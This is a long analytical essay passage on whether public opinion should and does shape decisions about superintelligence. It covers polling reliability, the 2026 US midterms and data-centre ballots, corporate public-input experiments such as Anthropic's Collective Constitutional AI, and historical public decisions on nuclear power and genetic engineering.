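In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied how stable such opinions are by comparing the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65 percent took the same side two years later, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had answered at random. If some people have firm opinions and everyone else answers at random, only 30 percent need firm opinions to produce Converse's figure, because half of the other 70 percent will repeat their answer by chance.

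John Zaller gave a less bleak explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue, and they answer according to whichever comes to mind. A man might think of his wife's cancer when an interviewer mentions medical research and of killer robots when the interviewer mentions losing control, and answer sincerely both times. Slingshot Strategies found this kind of mixture when it asked 1,087 adults to say aloud how they felt about AI for its *Focus Poll* (2026). The largest group, 33 percent, were "concerned but mixed".

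If Zaller is right, support for a ban will tend to be higher when a survey describes risks first. Earlier questions can also greatly change people's answers. In a 1948 experiment, about 36 percent of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States when that question came first. The figure rose to 73 percent when people were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

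Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI in a reasonably balanced way, mentioning both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But it also told people that many researchers expected a jump from expert-level to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which might alarm someone who had never heard the idea. The AI Policy Institute's survey was less balanced in places. One statement combined two claims, that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure someone addressed it. Although 84 percent agreed, a person who doubted the risk but still wanted Congress to be careful had no good way to answer. In the published order, questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons and an off switch came before the choice between a ban and standards.

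Pollsters can avoid some of this by offering a "not sure" option. Eileen Yam, a Pew researcher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI. She said Pew also avoids technical terms and asks about general attitudes.

General attitudes seem fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in early 2026 and again in the summer, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough to be chance. But Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months. People can also change their minds in opposite directions without moving the average, so a stable average is better evidence about the country than about any one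 voter.

### Who paid for the poll and who answered it

The groups that commission most polls on superintelligence want particular answers. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 Statement, and the AI Policy Institute writes in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* that its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and is looking for regulation.

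Such groups can get a helpful headline from real figures by choosing which questions to ask and which results to promote. For one poll in February 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote pairs of opposing statements and had 1,004 likely voters choose between them. It published the results as *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a title that makes disagreement sound like hostility to humanity.

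Journalists can exaggerate the results further. In 2023 YouGov asked 1,118 American voters, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, whether regulation should aim to delay superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described the majority as wanting to stop anyone from ever achieving superintelligence.

Still, the institute deserves credit for publishing both the result in which a ban lost badly and the full wording of its questions. An advocate's poll is useful when outsiders can read the questions and work out what was missing.

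The samples are a separate problem. The AI Policy Institute uses opt-in panels, which anyone can join online, often for a small reward. Roser left such polls out of the Our World in Data comparison because their results can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent did. People who click through a survey without reading it can make a rare opinion look much more common than it is.

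Random answers matter less when a result is lopsided. If a tenth of the AI Policy Institute's sample had answered at random between agreeing and disagreeing, the 82 percent who wanted companies to demonstrate control first would still represent a large majority. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. But the poll's 4.2-point margin of error covers only sampling error, not the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently about technology from people who don't.

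### What legislators can use

Americans want more regulation of AI however pollsters word the question. The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions and found between 59 and 78 percent in favour of federal oversight. Annenberg's 68 percent comes from a random sample and a pollster with no stake in the result. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation might harm innovation. Many were receptive, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic regulation proposals they considered.

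Support also looks strong for making developers prove they can control superhuman AI before building it. Its exact size is less certain, because the best figures come from advocacy groups and the neutral pollsters in the table asked about other things. Only 8 percent of people in AP-NORC's poll and 2 percent in Blue Rose's want AI to go faster.

Other findings depend heavily on the question. Support for a ban ranges from 68 percent for the Sanders and Casar proposal to 21 percent when mandatory standards are the alternative. Support for international cooperation, which any lasting ban would need, also depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed it. In a Fox News poll in May, voters split 51 to 49 between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, according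 to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*.

A legislator can therefore learn from polls which direction most voters favour and which policies they would find unacceptable, such as leaving superintelligence to the companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, so a law that ignored human control would also be hard to defend.

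Polls are much less useful for writing the law. Few survey respondents would notice how broadly the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence or be able to say which tests a model should pass.

Views on timing are just as difficult to measure. The 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast might want it to slow down by a tenth or stop for 50 years. To find out, a pollster would have to mention the possible drawbacks of a delay, such as later cures, and ask how many years of delay people would accept for a given reduction in the risk of extinction. Some respondents would probably guess, as Converse's did. The pollster could identify many of them by asking the same people again six months later.

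## Whether public opinion changes what legislators and AI companies do

Polls aren't binding, so they matter only if people with power pay attention to them. Political scientists have tested whether legislators pay attention by telling some of them, but not others, what their voters think.

### Telling legislators what their voters think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their own districts. They found that these legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than those who received nothing. Because the selection was random, differences in party or character are unlikely to explain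 this.

The information was fairly rough. If the answers were spread evenly over the state's 70 House districts, each district had about 150, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. New Mexico paid its legislators no salary, and few could have afforded their own poll. A US senator with a full-time staff and a pollster might learn less from such a mailing.

Legislators also talk to one another, so those who received the results may have passed them on to the other half. If this changed votes in the other half too, the comparison would understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, tried to allow for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock later corrected the paper because of a coding error, so the larger figure is best ignored.

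*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports two later field experiments that offered 2,346 legislators accurate figures on their constituents' opinions through an online dashboard. Surveys had shown that American legislators and their staff systematically misjudge those opinions. Only 11 percent of the legislators looked at the dashboard in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who did look were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents wanted, according to a summary of the paper on poliscidata.com.

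The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators a few numbers about decisions they were about to make, while Kalla and Porter invited busy people to look up data when they had no particular reason to. Kalla and Porter also measured beliefs, not votes. So few people opened their dashboard that even a useful one would have had little effect overall. If it had made those who opened it 20 points more accurate, average accuracy among everyone invited would have risen by only about two points in the first experiment and half a point in the second.

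Campaigners who want polls on superintelligence to influence Congress should probably follow the New Mexico example. Most of their polls are national, and a senator from Wyoming can learn little about opinion in Wyoming from a national majority for a ban. Figures for each state, delivered in the week of a committee vote, would be more likely to sway legislators.

When legislators and voters agree, it may be because the legislators changed the voters' minds. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. The letters moved those constituents' opinions significantly towards the legislator's. Few people have firm views on superintelligence, so a popular senator could create some of the public support they later claim to be following.

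### Whose opinion counts

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known argument that ordinary Americans have little influence. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile of income, scored the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

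Middle-income opinion appeared to influence policy when considered alone, but its estimated influence fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and interest groups. The government adopted a change about 45 percent of the time when four in five affluent people favoured it, compared with 18 percent when only one in five did.

Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method could miss influence by ordinary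 citizens.

Gilens and Page had already described their result as "democracy by coincidence", meaning that ordinary people often get what they want because the affluent want it too. Both sides can be right about the numbers. A count of wins gives a mild disagreement about a minor rule the same weight as a bitter one about taxes, so a 53–47 split doesn't prove that the two groups have equal power. But it makes the popular summary of the study, that America is an oligarchy, look exaggerated.

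A less disputed finding from the same data, and one that matters more for superintelligence, is that even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. Opponents can block a bill at many points in American lawmaking. This protects whatever is already happening, and companies are already trying to build superintelligence. A majority that wanted a ban would have to get a bill through both houses of Congress and past the president, while the companies would need to block it at only one of those stages.

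### Why a large majority can be ignored

Legislators worry more about how many people will change their vote over an issue than about how many disagree with them, so its salience can matter more than the size of the majority.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, 70,000 of whom want superintelligence banned. Most of them care more about prices and health care, and only 1 percent would stop voting for a representative who opposed the ban. The other 30,000 voters oppose it. Some of them work in data centres or own shares in AI companies, and 5 percent of the group would stop voting for a representative who supported the ban. The representative would lose 1,500 votes by supporting the ban but only 700 by opposing it. A representative who thinks only about re-election would therefore oppose the ban, even though 70 percent of the district wants it. The majority would prevail only if its members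 were at least 43 percent as likely as their opponents to change their vote over the issue.

Money can give companies a further advantage over the public, since a company can give millions to defeat a candidate and a worried parent usually can't. But how much voters care about AI can change quickly. A serious accident involving AI could turn a weak preference into the main reason for a vote, and a careful politician might want to have publicly supported safeguards beforehand.

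### AI in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. Both used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

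Most of the AI industry's midterm money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), part of the industry's aim was to punish lawmakers who pushed for state AI rules.

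The clearest test of that threat was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so other legislators may conclude that writing AI laws is risky. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give the industry an ally.

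In the general election, the AI industry spent the most in a competitive race on a candidate who lost. Leading the Future's committees backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the committees' spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham closer to $4.1 million.

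White's race-by-race account includes wins for the other side. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped win her primary, and she also lost. But Public First also spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican win a primary, and he lost in November.

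Success rates are a poor guide to what any of this money achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how super PACs improve their records by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported shortly before the election that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

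### Whether AI moved any votes

The 2026 midterm results fit two explanations. One is that voters punished candidates allied with the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned hard against data centres. The other explanation is that Democrats were having a very good year and would have beaten most of these Republicans whatever voters thought about AI. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters said their vote for Congress was meant to oppose President Trump, and roughly half called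 the cost of living and corruption crucial.

The second explanation has better support. A majority wants action on AI, but the issue decides few votes. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

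CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in its exit polls called data centres a major factor. The apparent conflict with Buchanan probably comes from the questions, since a voter can call several things major factors but only one the most important. The same exit polls found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

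Even 1 percent of voters could decide a very close race. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that midterm voters favoured more regulation of AI by a 48-point margin. If the 1 percent who voted mainly on AI had split the same way between the parties, and would otherwise have divided evenly, they would have shifted the result by about half a percentage point, which is not enough to win Texas.

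Campaign groups have an interest in exaggerating the effect. Climate Power publicised an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage with battleground voters on data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A lead on an issue doesn't show that the issue won votes. A better test would be whether Democrats who campaigned against data centres did better than similar Democrats in similar places who didn't.

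Some evidence suggests that politicians changed their positions because they expected to face voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, thought they were responding to public resistance but acknowledged not having seen their internal polling. Abbott still lost, while Shapiro won.

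All of this concerns data centres much more than superintelligence. Voters can see a data centre and receive the electricity bill, and 40 of 41 local ballot contests went against development. Someone who voted to keep a data centre out of her county may not object to a company building superintelligence in another state.

Elections may change policy mainly by replacing legislators rather than by making them fear defeat. David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler studied US House seats that one party had barely won (*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, 2004). Winning narrowly gave that party a much better chance of keeping the seat at the next election. If fear of losing made members more moderate, those in safer seats should have voted differently in Congress, but the researchers found no such effect. Members voted according to their own views or their party's.

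The evidence from New Mexico suggests that legislators are more flexible on questions their parties haven't settled. AI may still be one of them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the discussion Mills covers that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places voting to restrict data centres. If the parties take opposite sides on superintelligence, polls will probably lose much of whatever influence they have now. The Democratic victory would then matter more, although President Trump could still use his veto to block any bill without two-thirds support in both houses.

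### What Anthropic did with a thousand people's opinions

AI companies aren't elected, so the public can influence them only through laws, as customers, or at the companies' invitation. The most thorough invitation was Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, run with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

About 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to say what rules an AI system should follow. Each person could write statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, more than 30 each on average. Anthropic's moderators removed statements that were hateful, meaningless, irrelevant or repetitive.

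Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. Anthropic preferred statements that both groups agreed with, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 95 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other agree with scores 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43. A statement that 70 percent of each group agrees with scores 0.49. If the groups are the same size, the two statements are equally popular overall, but the second ranks higher because its support is even across the groups.

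This kept out divisive ideas. A statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. A majority vote might have let the larger group impose its view. But excluding divisive ideas also meant that the final list left out some of the questions on which people most needed a decision.

Anthropic then merged similar statements and changed wording such as "The AI should" to "Choose the response that", because the training used the statements to compare answers. First, a model wrote answers, criticised them against a principle and revised them. Later, an AI system compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and training rewarded the model for answers like the ones picked. Anthropic trained one model on the public's list and another on its own list to compare them.

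About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on the public's principles and one trained on Anthropic's did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe them positively than to refuse to answer. The two models reflected similar political views.

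Public input measurably changed a model, making it less biased without obviously making it worse in other ways. It had far less effect on Anthropic's products. The only clause from the public that the company later used in a released model was about respecting people with disabilities, which few people at Anthropic are likely to have opposed.

A rule for choosing between two answers also could not have affected whether Anthropic built more powerful models.

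Anthropic didn't repeat the exercise when it replaced its constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* describes a much longer document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts. Long explanations are harder to assemble from a thousand people's short statements. But the document also covers larger questions, such as when Claude should accept human oversight, and the public arguably has a stronger claim to be heard on those.

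### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In May 2023 OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner used repeated rounds of online discussion, with AI summarising the answers, to write policies on how a chatbot should handle medical advice and questions about wars.

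In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI chose which changes to accept, and it revised the document in some places.

Meta's Community Forums, the deliberative polls run with Stanford, used larger samples and gave people more time to think, but they too left the decision with the company. Meta has given more power to its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that can overrule the company on whether an individual post on Facebook or Instagram stays up. The board's advice on general policy doesn't bind Meta, which ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025 before the board had reviewed the change.

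Ovadya and colleagues rate several of these processes on a scale from level 0, where the company decides alone, to level 5, where the company no longer controls when or how the public decides. The table also includes ratings on the same scale for the processes they did not rate.

| Process | What it decided | What the company had to do | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Principles for a research model | Nothing beyond the experiment | Moving from 0 to 1, according to Ovadya and colleagues |
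| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Trial rules for chatbots | Nothing | 1 at most |
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | Which answers people preferred | Nothing | 1 |
| Meta's Community Forums, from 2023 | Views on chatbots, AI agents and AI glasses | Nothing | 1, according to Ovadya and colleagues |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts | Whether a post stays up | Obey | 4, according to Ovadya and colleagues |
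| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | How Claude should behave | No public process | 0 |

The Oversight Board scores highest but represents the public least, since its members are neither elected nor drawn by lot. It shows that a large technology company can voluntarily bind itself to outsiders' decisions. Anthropic could have reached level 2 in 2023 by fixing in advance how it would merge statements and on what grounds it could reject them. A promise to adopt the result would have taken it to level 3.

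Ovadya and colleagues think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. The decision to build superintelligence meets all three conditions better than a decision about a chatbot's tone. Ovadya and colleagues say a company might, for example, hand over the decision about which safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

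They also answer the objection that only governments should do this. They argue that companies know more about their systems and can act faster than legislatures, so waiting for regulation makes the process depend on whoever moves slowest. That is a good reason to experiment inside companies, but a law would be safer for deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, because a company can abandon a voluntary process when a rival gets ahead.

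### What would count as real influence

Agreement between the public and legislators or AI companies is weak evidence that public opinion influenced them, because they may have wanted the same thing for different reasons. Cases in which they disagreed with the public at first would be better evidence.

Researchers could test how legislators respond to public opinion by repeating the New Mexico experiment with a bill on superintelligence. They would survey every district, send the results to a random half of the members a few days before the vote, and compare how the two halves voted. In the US House, 150 interviews in each of 435 districts would total about 65,000, so a state legislature would be cheaper to start with. Researchers could also track legislators who opposed AI regulation before the November 2026 election and won narrowly. If these legislators then changed their votes more often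 than similar colleagues with safe seats, that would be evidence that fear of voters affects how legislators vote.

An AI company could test whether public opinion affects its decisions by publishing a plan, such as training a model past a stated threshold by June, and then asking a representative group whether it should go ahead. If the group said no and the company waited, the public would have changed the plan, whereas a yes would show outsiders only that the group and the company agreed. The company would also need to publish every recommendation it rejected, with reasons, so that nobody mistook the one popular recommendation it adopted for the full list.

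## How earlier publics decided on dangerous technologies

Voters and citizens' panels have ruled on nuclear power, genetic engineering and, this year, data centres. Agreement with experts is only a partial test of their judgement, because each decision was partly about how much risk to accept. Two other tests are whether they took in the evidence and what happened afterwards. The alternative is to let insiders decide, as in 1945, when a few physicists ruled on a possible danger to the whole planet.

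### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon took charge of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he later told Horgan in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

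Emil Konopinski later studied in more detail whether a nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. The fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. A 1946 account of the calculations, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the losses would always be greater. Even on pessimistic assumptions, and at temperatures no bomb of the time could produce, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. The physicists still wanted more research because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

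Hours before the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. The public could not object, because it did not know the bomb existed. Secrecy also worsened more ordinary dangers. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that waiting for a storm to pass would have been much safer, but more local people would have been awake to see the explosion. The test went ahead before sunrise, and fallout landed on ranches and villages that had not been warned.

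In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Horgan's account of the same interview gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, but infers that if Compton did use it, he considered a risk of that size close to the limit of what was acceptable in the war.

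With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the risk could no longer be justified by the need to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first, as it might have been earlier. Nobody outside the project was in a position to point this out.

The physicists were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, which is some evidence that a small group of experts can answer a factual question correctly. But in 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium. Its fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

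### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4.

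Asilomar is a good example of scientists restraining themselves, but many of those deciding wanted to do the experiments. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, and nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

Some of those people had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. After two public hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

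The City of Cambridge (1976) left the choice of members to its manager, James Sullivan, who explained his reasoning in a letter to the council. He picked residents who did no scientific research, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. He decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he thought few of them had open minds.

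The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for their laboratory plans. Cambridge Day reports that members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

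They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council agreed 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test their bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics and to try to monitor whether any survived in workers' intestines. It banned the most dangerous class of experiments and allowed a new city committee to inspect the laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

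The best evidence that the board did its job well is that George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research and lost, told The Harvard Crimson that it had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

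Sullivan chose the board's members himself, unlike in a modern citizens' assembly. Cambridge was also a university city, and the board's question was narrower than whether anyone should alter genes at all. Still, the residents on the board understood a technical dispute well enough to write conditions that both sides could respect.

### Austria's unused nuclear plant

By 1978 Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, but had not switched it on. The government had organised public debates between experts for and against nuclear power. In a referendum on November 5, voters rejected a law that would have allowed the plant to start. The vote was 50.5 percent against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million.

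It is hard to know how many voters were voting about nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. If as few as 15,000 people voted no for that reason alone, they decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election comfortably. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and Zwentendorf never produced electricity.

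The accidents at Three Mile Island, less than five months after the vote, and at Chernobyl in 1986 seemed to support the voters' decision. But German plants of the same design as Austria's ran for about 30 years without a serious release of radiation, and Austria built a coal-fired station near the rejected plant.

A plant of Zwentendorf's size, running 80 percent of the time, would have produced about 4.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Common estimates for Europe are about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour from coal, mainly through air pollution, and well under one from nuclear power, including accidents. If coal had replaced the whole output, the no vote would have caused about 120 deaths a year. The real number was probably much lower, because the coal station had modern filters and Austria also used hydropower and imports. Even so, a cautious vote can cause deaths that nobody notices,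 which is Bostrom's worry about delaying superintelligence.

### Two Swiss votes on genetic engineering

Swiss citizens can force a binding national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. In June 1998 they voted on whether to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on them. The government and the drug companies opposed the ban, and scientists marched against it. Two-thirds of voters rejected it.

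In November 2005, Swiss voters voted on a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and keeping genetically modified farm animals. The government again recommended voting no, but this time nearly 56 percent voted yes.

These results are consistent if voters distinguished between medicine and food. The ban proposed in 1998 would have stopped laboratories from breeding modified mice to study disease and threatened jobs in the drug industry. The moratorium allowed research to continue and took away nothing most shoppers wanted. Another explanation is that the drug companies, a major Swiss industry, campaigned much harder in 1998. Wording probably mattered as well as campaign spending, since the narrower proposal gave opponents much less to attack.

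A Swiss research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence that genetically modified crops harm health or the environment. Parliament has nevertheless extended the moratorium repeatedly, and it was still in force 20 years after the vote. This supports Bostrom's fear that a temporary ban can become permanent, although it was parliament that extended the ban beyond the five years voters had asked for.

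### Italy after Fukushima

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, 94 percent of Italian voters chose to repeal the law that would have allowed new reactors. The size of that majority may not reflect panic about nuclear power, because between 94 and 96 percent also voted for repeal on each of the day's three other questions, two about water services and one about letting ministers postpone their trials.

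The referendum rules explain much of this result. An Italian referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of the electorate votes, so people who want to keep the law do better to stay home. Turnout was about 55 percent, and roughly half of all registered voters supported repealing the nuclear law. Fukushima's main effect may have been to raise turnout, because no repeal referendum had reached the required level since 1995.

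Other votes suggest that accidents influence voters but do not determine the result. Italians also voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, but Austrians had rejected the Zwentendorf plant before both Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2016, five years after Fukushima, Swiss voters decided by 54 to 46 percent against closing their reactors early.

Changing one's mind after an accident can be sensible. Fukushima showed that a rich country with skilled engineers could lose control of several reactors at once. But voters may give one vivid event too much weight, and the same could happen in a referendum held soon after an AI disaster. Italy could change course, and in 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. A second vote a few years later could similarly lift a ban on superintelligence, but it might come too late if the first vote had allowed superintelligence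 to be built.

### The data centre votes of 2026

The closest thing to a public vote on AI itself came on November 3, 2026, when voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of them were in Ohio. Granville, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

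Many results were lopsided. A campaigner said that several Ohio measures passed with upwards of 70 percent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). That is close to the 76 percent of voters who said in an NBC exit poll that they would oppose a data centre in their community (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The majority against data centres mostly survived at the ballot box, unlike the large majorities that polls found for gun checks, which shrank. A ban on data centres changes the law but keeps a town as it is, so people who dislike change can comfortably vote for it.

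In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) reports that they banned data centres in the same election. Ballotpedia (2026) counted 33 recall efforts over data centres in the first half of the year.

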